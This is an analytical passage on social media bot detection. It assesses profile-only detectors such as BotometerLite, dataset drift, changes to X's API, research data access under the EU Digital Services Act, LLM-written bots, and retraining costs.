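Papers often use the same name for different snapshots of a dataset. *BotArtist* lists 353 bots and 340 humans for rtbust, which is fewer than the original numbers but more than De Nicola and colleagues could still download. Two detectors with different results on "rtbust" may therefore have been evaluated on different accounts. Researchers could avoid this by saving the user objects and posts when they label the accounts, but they may not be able to keep the data. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete their existing datasets.

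### A replication at Carleton College

Profile-only detectors should be relatively easy to replicate because their features are few and simple to calculate. Carleton College's *Social Bot Detection* describes a project that replicated Yang and colleagues' random forest and tested how robust its results were. Like the original paper, the project aimed for a detector that is fast enough for real-time use and also works on unfamiliar bots.

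Even a careful replication of this paper can produce different numbers. A random forest samples accounts and features at random, so two forests trained on the same data differ slightly. The likelihood of a screen name depends on which 2 million names the team used to estimate it. Anyone who starts from account IDs gets only the accounts that still exist, with their current follower counts.

The choice of training data is harder to reproduce than the features. Yang and colleagues chose it using six tests, one of which measured agreement with Botometer version 3. Their detector runs without Botometer, but because version 3 is no longer available, a new team would need the original scores to repeat that test. With only the other five tests, the team could end up choosing a random forest trained on different data.

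### Fields that disappear or change their meaning

A profile-only detector has few inputs, so removing or redefining even one field can make a noticeable difference. For example, Yang and colleagues explain that in 2019 Twitter kept the location setting, `geo_enabled`, in the user object but set it to "false" for everyone out of concern for privacy.

Ferrara's ten-feature detector from 2017 used the location setting to help recognise humans. On profiles collected after the change to this setting, it would have treated every account as having location turned off. Bot scores would probably have risen for all accounts, although the accounts were the same. Deleting the setting outright would have been less harmful to an existing detector, because it would at least have caused an error message.

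BotometerLite relies on profile data from version 1 of the API, but version 2 changed the whole user object. BotArtist was designed to use features that can be calculated from either version. It leaves out the number of likes and the two design settings, which account for four of BotometerLite's 20 features. Filling these gaps with zeros would make every account look as if it had never liked a post. BotometerLite treats few likes as a sign of a bot, so scores would rise for no good reason. Retraining the random forest without the missing features would be safer.

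Twitter used to give the verified badge to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, but in November 2022 it began selling the badge to subscribers. *Duplicating Deceit* therefore counts only the 213 accounts that were verified before the change. None of them scored above 0.9.

BotArtist's Ukraine collection includes profiles from before and after November 2022, when the verified badge became available by paid subscription, so the same value in its "verified" column can have two meanings. A detector that learned from older data that verified accounts are human would be more likely to classify a bot as human if its owner had paid for the badge. Detectors trained on TwiBot-20 are especially at risk because the badge is such a strong predictor in that dataset. User objects saved before the change keep the badge's old meaning, which is another reason to record when each profile was collected.

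### Legal access under the Digital Services Act

Stored data can't be used to measure how well a detector works on X today. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* argues that nobody can reliably verify a detector's performance without up-to-date datasets, which few researchers can now afford. European Union law offers another way to get them.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, and their work must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. Bot research has a good claim to qualify, because the Act requires platforms to consider automated exploitation of their services when they assess these risks. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data through a separate procedure.

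In early 2024, Yang and colleagues were unsure whether researchers would get the data they needed. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for failing to meet its obligations, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The Commission also found X's paid verification badge deceptive, because users can buy it without X meaningfully checking who they are.

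Full compliance would help behaviour-based detectors most, because they need far more data per account. It would help less with reproducing older studies. A suspended account is no longer publicly visible, so the right to public data doesn't cover it. A team rechecking the bots from the 2018 US midterms would also struggle to argue that it is studying a risk in the EU. The procedure for non-public data might cover suspended accounts if X still has their records. Otherwise, the only source is a copy that someone saved at the time.

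## Whether profile-only detectors keep working as bots change

*BotArtist* notes that bot makers increasingly know which features researchers use and design new bots around them. Yang and colleagues, for example, published the 20 features behind BotometerLite in 2019. A profile-only detector seems especially vulnerable to this because it has few inputs and the account's owner controls many of them.

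A profile-only detector's rule can become outdated as bots change. Retraining on newer accounts fixes this if the profiles of bots and humans still differ. If they no longer do, the detector needs another kind of data.

### Which features are cheap to imitate

The table sorts BotometerLite's 20 features by what determines their values.

| What determines the value | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
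| The owner's choices | Length of names and description, digits in names, screen-name likelihood, two design settings | 8 |
| A payment to X | Verified badge | 1 |
| The account's own activity | Posts, friends and likes, and their growth rates | 6 |
| Other accounts | Followers and lists, and their growth rates | 4 |
| Both its own activity and other accounts | Followers per friend | 1 |

An account's owner controls 15 of the 20 profile features, and can choose an ordinary name and fill in the description for free. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now do this for thousands of accounts. Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025) warn in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* that such models let bots generate human-like profiles and posts, which could weaken detectors that rely on either.

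Language models don't make BotometerLite much easier to evade than it already was. It uses only the number of characters in a description, so better wording makes no difference. Plausible screen names were also easy to get long before language models.

The main argument for profile features is that the counts in a profile record what an account has done. The creation date never changes, and followers take time to collect. *BotArtist* adds that most bots exist to promote something, so they need an audience. An audience is hard to build without a lot of activity, which shows up in the profile.

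If that is right, a bot can look normal only by doing less. Suppose a bot posts 500 times a day and its owner cuts this to 16 to match an ordinary user. The owner would then need about 31 accounts to publish as much as before, and each would need its own followers.

Bots can acquire a profile history that looks normal. Their operators can buy followers, and accounts get older without any effort. Some of the bots that Ferrara found in the MacronLeaks discussion had been silent for months, which lowered their average posting rates. Profile history is probably most useful against bots that depend on volume and least useful against those that need only a few well-timed posts.

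### Old features on newer bots

De Nicola and colleagues tested whether features designed for early bots still work on later ones. They took their profile and timeline features from Cresci and colleagues' 2015 work on fake followers and applied them to accounts that mostly dated from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the results for random forests.

| Bots | Compared with | Precision, profile | Recall, profile | Recall, timeline |
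|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots | Celebrities | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Self-declared bots | Verified users | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Stock-market bots | Other accounts posting about shares | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Coordinated reposters (rtbust) | Other Italian accounts | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fake followers | Verified users | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

De Nicola and colleagues conclude that well-known features that take little computation can still detect bots as they evolve, including some that work in teams. They ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about whether an account is a bot. Follower count ranked fourth for the stock-market accounts, with 87% of the information gain of the top feature, the share of reposts.

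The exception is fake followers, which used to be among the simplest bots. In 2015, Cresci and colleagues' lightweight classifiers correctly labelled more than 95% of the accounts in their dataset. On the newer accounts, the best profile-based classifier missed 59 of 217 fake followers and wrongly flagged about 26 verified users. De Nicola and colleagues take this as a sign that fake followers now blend in better. A random forest that used only the share of posts from unofficial apps found just 3% of the fake followers.

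The change may be smaller than it looks, because the minimum of 400 posts removed most of the fake followers and kept the ones that most resembled real users. Recall was also low partly because bots were so rare in the training data. Fake followers have probably become harder to find, but this experiment can't show how much harder. Timeline features detected even fewer of them, so the problem isn't limited to profile data.

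Results on the two large TwiBot datasets support the same conclusion. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, the profile-only forest with 20 features was about seven percentage points less accurate on TwiBot-22 than on TwiBot-20, and BotRGCN, which also uses posts and contacts, was about six points less accurate. The datasets also differ in their labels and share of bots, so the drops don't measure only change over time. But if newer bots had learned to disguise only their profiles, BotRGCN's accuracy should have fallen clearly less than the forest's, and it fell almost as much.

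### Old training data on newer bots

All these classifiers were trained and tested on accounts from the same period. The results therefore show that old features still work, but not that a detector trained on older accounts would still detect newer bots.

Cresci's 2020 review, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, describes successive generations of bots, each more like genuine accounts than the last. *BotArtist* cites it for the observation that newer bots can get past text-based detectors by posting content stolen from real users. De Nicola and colleagues divide the research into similar stages:

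- From about 2010 to 2014, most detectors were classifiers that judged each account separately.
- Until about 2019, several teams looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike.
- Since then, researchers have tried to build general-purpose classifiers that can also recognise members of a group individually.

The return to judging accounts one by one helps profile-only detectors, which can't judge them any other way. It also makes the training data more important, because such a classifier learns only from the bots in that data. Yang and colleagues explain that accuracy declines on accounts that differ a lot from the training data in topic, language or behaviour.

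Old training data can make a detector worse. Yang and colleagues' profile-only random forest did much better on the 2018 midterm accounts when its training data left out three datasets, including caverlee, whose bots date from around 2010. Botometer's training data included caverlee until version 4 in 2020.

Human users' profiles also change. Twitter opened in 2006, so the oldest accounts were six years old in 2012 and are 20 in 2026. If someone posts heavily for three years and then loses interest, their average posting rate over the account's lifetime falls every year after that. A detector trained on profiles from 2018 may misjudge such people even if bots haven't changed.

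There is also some evidence that detectors keep working. Matyjaszek reports that classifiers for comments on Polish Reddit still performed well on data from 2025. They mostly use the comment's text, along with the username and posting time. However, many of the bots in this dataset say that they are bots, so their owners have no reason to change them to avoid detection.

### Bots that write with language models

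Language models were supposed to make bots much harder to detect, and for detectors that read posts, they probably have. The effect on profile-only detectors is less obvious. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, tested different kinds of data separately on two sets of bots that use language models:

- fox8 is a network of 1,140 real Twitter bots that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. The dataset adds 1,140 humans from older collections.
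- BotSim-24 has 1,906 bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 humans.

The team's detector, TRACE-Bot, uses three kinds of data. The profile data include counts, settings, the creation date and the wording of the description. The behaviour data are the order in which an account publishes original posts, reposts and replies, and how much a compression program can shrink that sequence, which indicates how repetitive it is. The post data are scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. About half the test accounts were bots, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

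| Data used | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Behaviour and AI-text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |

In Wang and colleagues' table, a detector using only profile data did as well as one using all three kinds of data on fox8, and slightly better on BotSim-24. These results don't support their argument that a detector needs all three.

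These results may overstate how well profile data works, because both datasets offer easy shortcuts. The human accounts in the fox8 dataset come from four collections published between 2017 and 2019, including gilani-17 and botometer-feedback, so none of them can have been created after 2019. A detector can therefore identify any bot created later from its creation date alone. In BotSim-24, the simulation assigned the bots' profiles, so an accuracy of 99% may only mean that those profiles were unrealistic.

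The comparison also puts behavioural data at a disadvantage, because the sequence of posts, reposts and replies leaves out most of what a timeline contains, such as the time between posts and the share of posts with links. Other detectors that used more data did well on fox8, including one that combines profiles, posts and contacts and reached 98%.

Including a language model in the detector doesn't guarantee success either. LMBot, which combines a language model with information about an account's contacts, had an F1 of 0.90 on fox8 and 0.43 on BotSim-24. Flagging every account as a bot would have given an F1 of about 0.67.

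A harder test is to train detectors on ordinary bots and then apply them to bots that use language models. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, trained ten detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on several simulations, including BotSim-24 and OASIS.

| Detectors | Accuracy on OASIS | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Four that use profile data | 67–73% | 71–78% |
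| One that uses text | 68% | 51% |
| Five that use the network of contacts | 71–86% | 73–90% |

Detectors using profile data reach 99% accuracy on BotSim-24 in Wang and colleagues' test but at most 78% here, probably because a detector trained on TwiBot-22 can't learn the quirks of the simulation. Even 78% isn't impressive if the team used the whole dataset, because two-thirds of its accounts are bots, so flagging every account as a bot would be right 66% of the time.

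Some of the network results are hard to explain. BotRGCN scored 90% on BotSim-24 after training on TwiBot-22, but its variants reached only 57% to 69% in Wang and colleagues' test, which should have been easier because its training and test accounts came from the same dataset. One team may have prepared the network data badly, or the two teams may have tested on different accounts.

Ran and colleagues expect an account's network of contacts to stay useful, because patterns of who follows whom are harder for a bot to copy than names and posts. Their own detector relies on such patterns and did well on four datasets, but these date from 2022 or earlier, before language-model bots were common. The detector also needs information on which of an account's contacts are bots. Bu and colleagues found that simulated bots could be designed to evade network-based detectors too. Against these bots, BotRGCN's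 accuracy fell to between 70% and 72%, about the same as that of the profile-based detectors.

The profile results in that last comparison may be unreliable. For three of the four profile-based detectors, the paper reports identical scores on two different simulations, which looks like a copying error.

Whether generated text harms behaviour-based detectors more than profile-only ones depends on how much they rely on wording. It clearly harms those that do rely on it. The text-based detector scored 51% on BotSim-24, no better than chance, and Botometer's language and sentiment features would presumably suffer too. But much behavioural data has nothing to do with wording. RTbust uses only the times of posts, and De Nicola and colleagues' timeline features only count links, hashtags, mentions and reposts, all of which can stay the same when a language model writes better posts.

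The main argument for profile data is that a convincing account history takes time or money to build. None of the simulations can test this, because a simulated account can be given any creation date and any number of followers. Testing it requires real bots, and fox8 is the only set of them in these tests.

### Mastodon, Bluesky and Reddit

Bots also change by moving to other platforms. CheckFirst's *Roska bridge* (2026) describes thousands of inauthentic accounts on Mastodon that also reached Bluesky through a bridge, a service that copies posts from one network to the other. Bluesky removed some of them, but moderators on Mastodon consistently failed to stop them. Mastodon has thousands of independently run servers, each with its own moderators, so nobody can remove a campaign from the whole network at once.

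CheckFirst found the accounts with rules specific to this campaign's methods. A general profile-only detector might not detect them reliably, because a bridged account has a profile on each network. The copy on Bluesky may have a different creation date and far fewer followers than the original, so it could get a different score. The same could happen to a human's account copied through the same bridge.

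Most of the usual profile features exist on Mastodon too. GATV (2026), a research group at the Technical University of Madrid, announced a detector for Mastodon and Bluesky that recognises different types of accounts with high accuracy. The detector uses both profile data and content, so its accuracy doesn't show that profile data alone is enough.

The data that accompany the study make it possible to separate the two. The *Bot Into The Fediverse Dataset* (2025) describes Mastodon accounts from January and February 2025 and labels each as a bot or not. The columns fall into these groups:

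- Eleven numbers come from the profile: seven about the username, plus followers, followed accounts, posts and account age.
- A language model's numerical summary of the profile description also needs only the profile.
- Seven averages, such as links and replies per post, require the account's last 40 posts.
- A second numerical summary represents the text of the posts.

Anyone can train one classifier on the profile columns and another on all the columns, then compare their accuracy to see how much the posts contribute. BotometerLite can't run on the same accounts, because only nine of its 20 features can be calculated from these columns. One missing feature is the likelihood of the screen name, since the dataset leaves out the names themselves to protect users.

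Even a good result would show only that profile data work on Mastodon. To show that a detector transfers, researchers would have to train it on Twitter accounts and test it on Mastodon accounts without retraining. An account with 500 followers is unremarkable on Twitter but may be popular on a small Mastodon server, so a rule about follower counts learned on one platform could easily be wrong on the other. Ratios such as followers per friend might transfer better than raw counts, though they also depend on how people on each platform follow others.

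Reddit is even less suitable. Its users mostly join topics rather than follow each other, so Matyjaszek considers most methods designed for Twitter inapplicable there. Ng and Carley built a detector for several platforms that can handle incomplete account data, but Matyjaszek reports that its accuracy on Reddit was only 35.7%. If its only labels were bot and human, reversing every label would have made it right 64% of the time, so the signals it had learned were evidently misleading on Reddit.

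Detectors seem to work better across languages than across platforms. Matyjaszek cites a 2019 detector by Knauth that performed well with language-independent features, including posting frequency, username length and follower ratios. Username length and follower ratios come directly from the profile, as does posting frequency if it is averaged over the account's lifetime.

### How often to retrain, and what it costs

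Botometer's developers retrained it about every two years until 2020, which gives a rough idea of how often a detector needs retraining. However, that interval is what one well-funded team managed, and a new kind of bot can appear at any time.

*BotArtist* argues that profile-based detectors need less upkeep than detectors that convert posts or networks into long lists of numbers. Those detectors fit the patterns in their training data almost perfectly but need frequent retraining. This is plausible for text, because topics change quickly. Patterns learned from bots' posts about the 2018 midterms are of little use in 2026, but following many accounts while attracting few followers is suspicious in any year.

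The computing costs little, as *BotArtist*'s whole pipeline ran on a single computer with a 16-core processor. The main expense is labelling. Yang and colleagues call obtaining new datasets "overwhelmingly expensive", because new classes of bots keep appearing and people usually have to label the accounts by hand.

Suppose a team wants 1,000 newly labelled accounts. Three people judge each account, spending two minutes per judgement and earning $20 an hour. The table uses X's 2026 prices for the data.

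| Expense | Profile-only detector | Detector that also uses 200 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling (100 hours) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Profiles | $10 | $10 |
| Posts | – | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,010 | $3,010 |

Scoring accounts from profile data alone costs about a hundredth as much as buying their timelines too, but retraining a profile-only detector costs two-thirds as much as retraining a behavioural one. Annotators have to read posts to label accounts for either detector, so a profile-only detector still needs behavioural data to stay up to date, even though it can run without it. If the annotators can't read these posts on X's website and the team has to buy the posts, retraining costs the same for both detectors.

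Yang and colleagues mention that researchers can label bots with less work by searching automatically for accounts that act in coordination, as they did for the 2018 midterms. A profile-only detector trained on these accounts might then recognise similar bots without needing their posts. Some of the labels would be wrong, though, because not all coordinated accounts are automated, and the training data would leave out bots that act alone.

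A team may not need many new labels. TRACE-Bot reached an F1 of 0.90 on fox8 with a tenth of its training data (fewer than 200 accounts) and improved little beyond 40%, although the shortcuts in that dataset probably make the task easier than usual. Old labels can also interfere with new ones, as they did in version 3 of Botometer, so dropping old data may help as much as adding new data.

A researcher can find out whether a detector needs retraining by checking 100 flagged accounts by hand. If 70 are bots, the precision is about 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. This won't reveal new kinds of bots that the detector misses, so the researcher also needs to check a random sample of the accounts it labelled human.
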